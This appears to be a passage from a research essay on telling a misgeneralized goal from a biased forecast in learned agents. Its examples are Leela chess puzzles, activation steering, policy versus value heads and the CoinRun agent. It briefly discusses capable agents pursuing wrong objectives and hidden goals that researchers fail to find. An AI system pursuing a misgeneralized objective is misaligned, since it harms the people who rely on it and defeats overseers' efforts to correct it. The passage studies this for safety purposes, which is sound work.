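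The network had the relevant information. The team had selected puzzles in which, once someone played the correct first move, the policy gave each of the player's later winning moves a probability above 50%. When they repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests, they found that the look-ahead still worked normally. The preference between moves changed, with the later layers increasingly favouring safe play. When the researchers pushed the activations in the opposite direction, the policy recovered the solution in 71.7% of the puzzles.

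This resembles the last row of the table of outcomes, in which the policy departs from a correct value, but the cause doesn't seem to be a simple preference for winning material. The correct move was a capture in 77.9% of the forgotten puzzles, and the policy replaced it with a quiet move in 68.3%. A preference for winning material would have favored the captures. But 87.3% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, so a bias against giving up material could account for part of the pattern.

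It is also unclear whether safe play is a goal or a habit here. Quiet moves are usually sensible, and the policy may just have learned to expect them. Sandmann and colleagues show that the policy's training target, the distribution of visits in a search, would have put almost all its weight on the solution, so training on these positions would have worked against the habit. The figures come from puzzles selected because the policy failed on them, so they don't measure how often Leela's policy and value disagree in normal games.

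Monroe and colleagues found a smaller gap when they tested networks without search. Their strongest network solved 93.5% of a set of puzzles when it played its policy's top move, and 97.2% when it evaluated the position after every legal move and chose the best move. The second method looks one move further ahead, which may explain much of the difference.

### Where an objective could be

The best place to look for an objective depends on how the agent chooses its actions. In AlphaZero with search, programmers coded part of the goal, including the preference for high values, but a bias in the network's estimates can still change the move. The value output is a sensible place to look in such an engine because the search uses it at almost every new position.

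An engine that evaluates the position after each legal move and picks the best move depends even more on the value. Its code still makes it prefer higher values, but it has no exact results from deeper in the game to correct a biased estimate.

When a network plays its policy's top move, the value output doesn't affect the choice. No hand-written rule compares outcomes either, so any objective the network has must come from its weights. A material bonus in the value would affect play only indirectly, through the searches that trained the policy. The CoinRun agent also acts directly from its policy. To find its objective, researchers would have to study that policy by changing the environment, as with the permeable wall, or by changing the activations that feed into its choices.

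What to investigate therefore depends on how the network chose its move. If Leela takes a useless queen with search switched on, the first thing to examine is the network's value for the resulting position. If it takes the queen using its policy alone, an accurate value for that position would not rule out a preference for material in the policy.

### What each mistake would cost

Researchers might find a strong material signal in a chess network, show that it raises the network's value output, and call it the network's goal. If the network was using material as evidence of the likely result, they would be mistaken, and suppressing the signal would worsen its forecasts in the many positions where material does predict the result. In a higher-stakes system, the same mistake might also lead researchers to believe they had removed a dangerous goal and stop looking for the real one.

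The opposite mistake is to treat a real preference as ignorance and apply the usual remedies of more data, a more accurate value estimate or a longer search. These can help when they happen to penalize the preference, as training on drawn fortresses would penalize a bonus for material. But they may not change a preference in the policy. In CoinRun, correcting the critic after training would not change the agent's route, because the actor no longer uses the critic.

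Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization might be more dangerous than a failure of capability, because a capable agent with the wrong objective can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent agent causes accidents.

In a fortress, either mistake loses at most half a point. For agents that act in the world, mistaking a wrong goal for a bad forecast is probably worse, because people would keep making the agent more capable without correcting its objective. That is a reason to run the internal test even when a bad forecast is the more likely explanation. But an influential feature isn't necessarily a goal, since a capable forecaster will contain many features that predict success and change its decisions.
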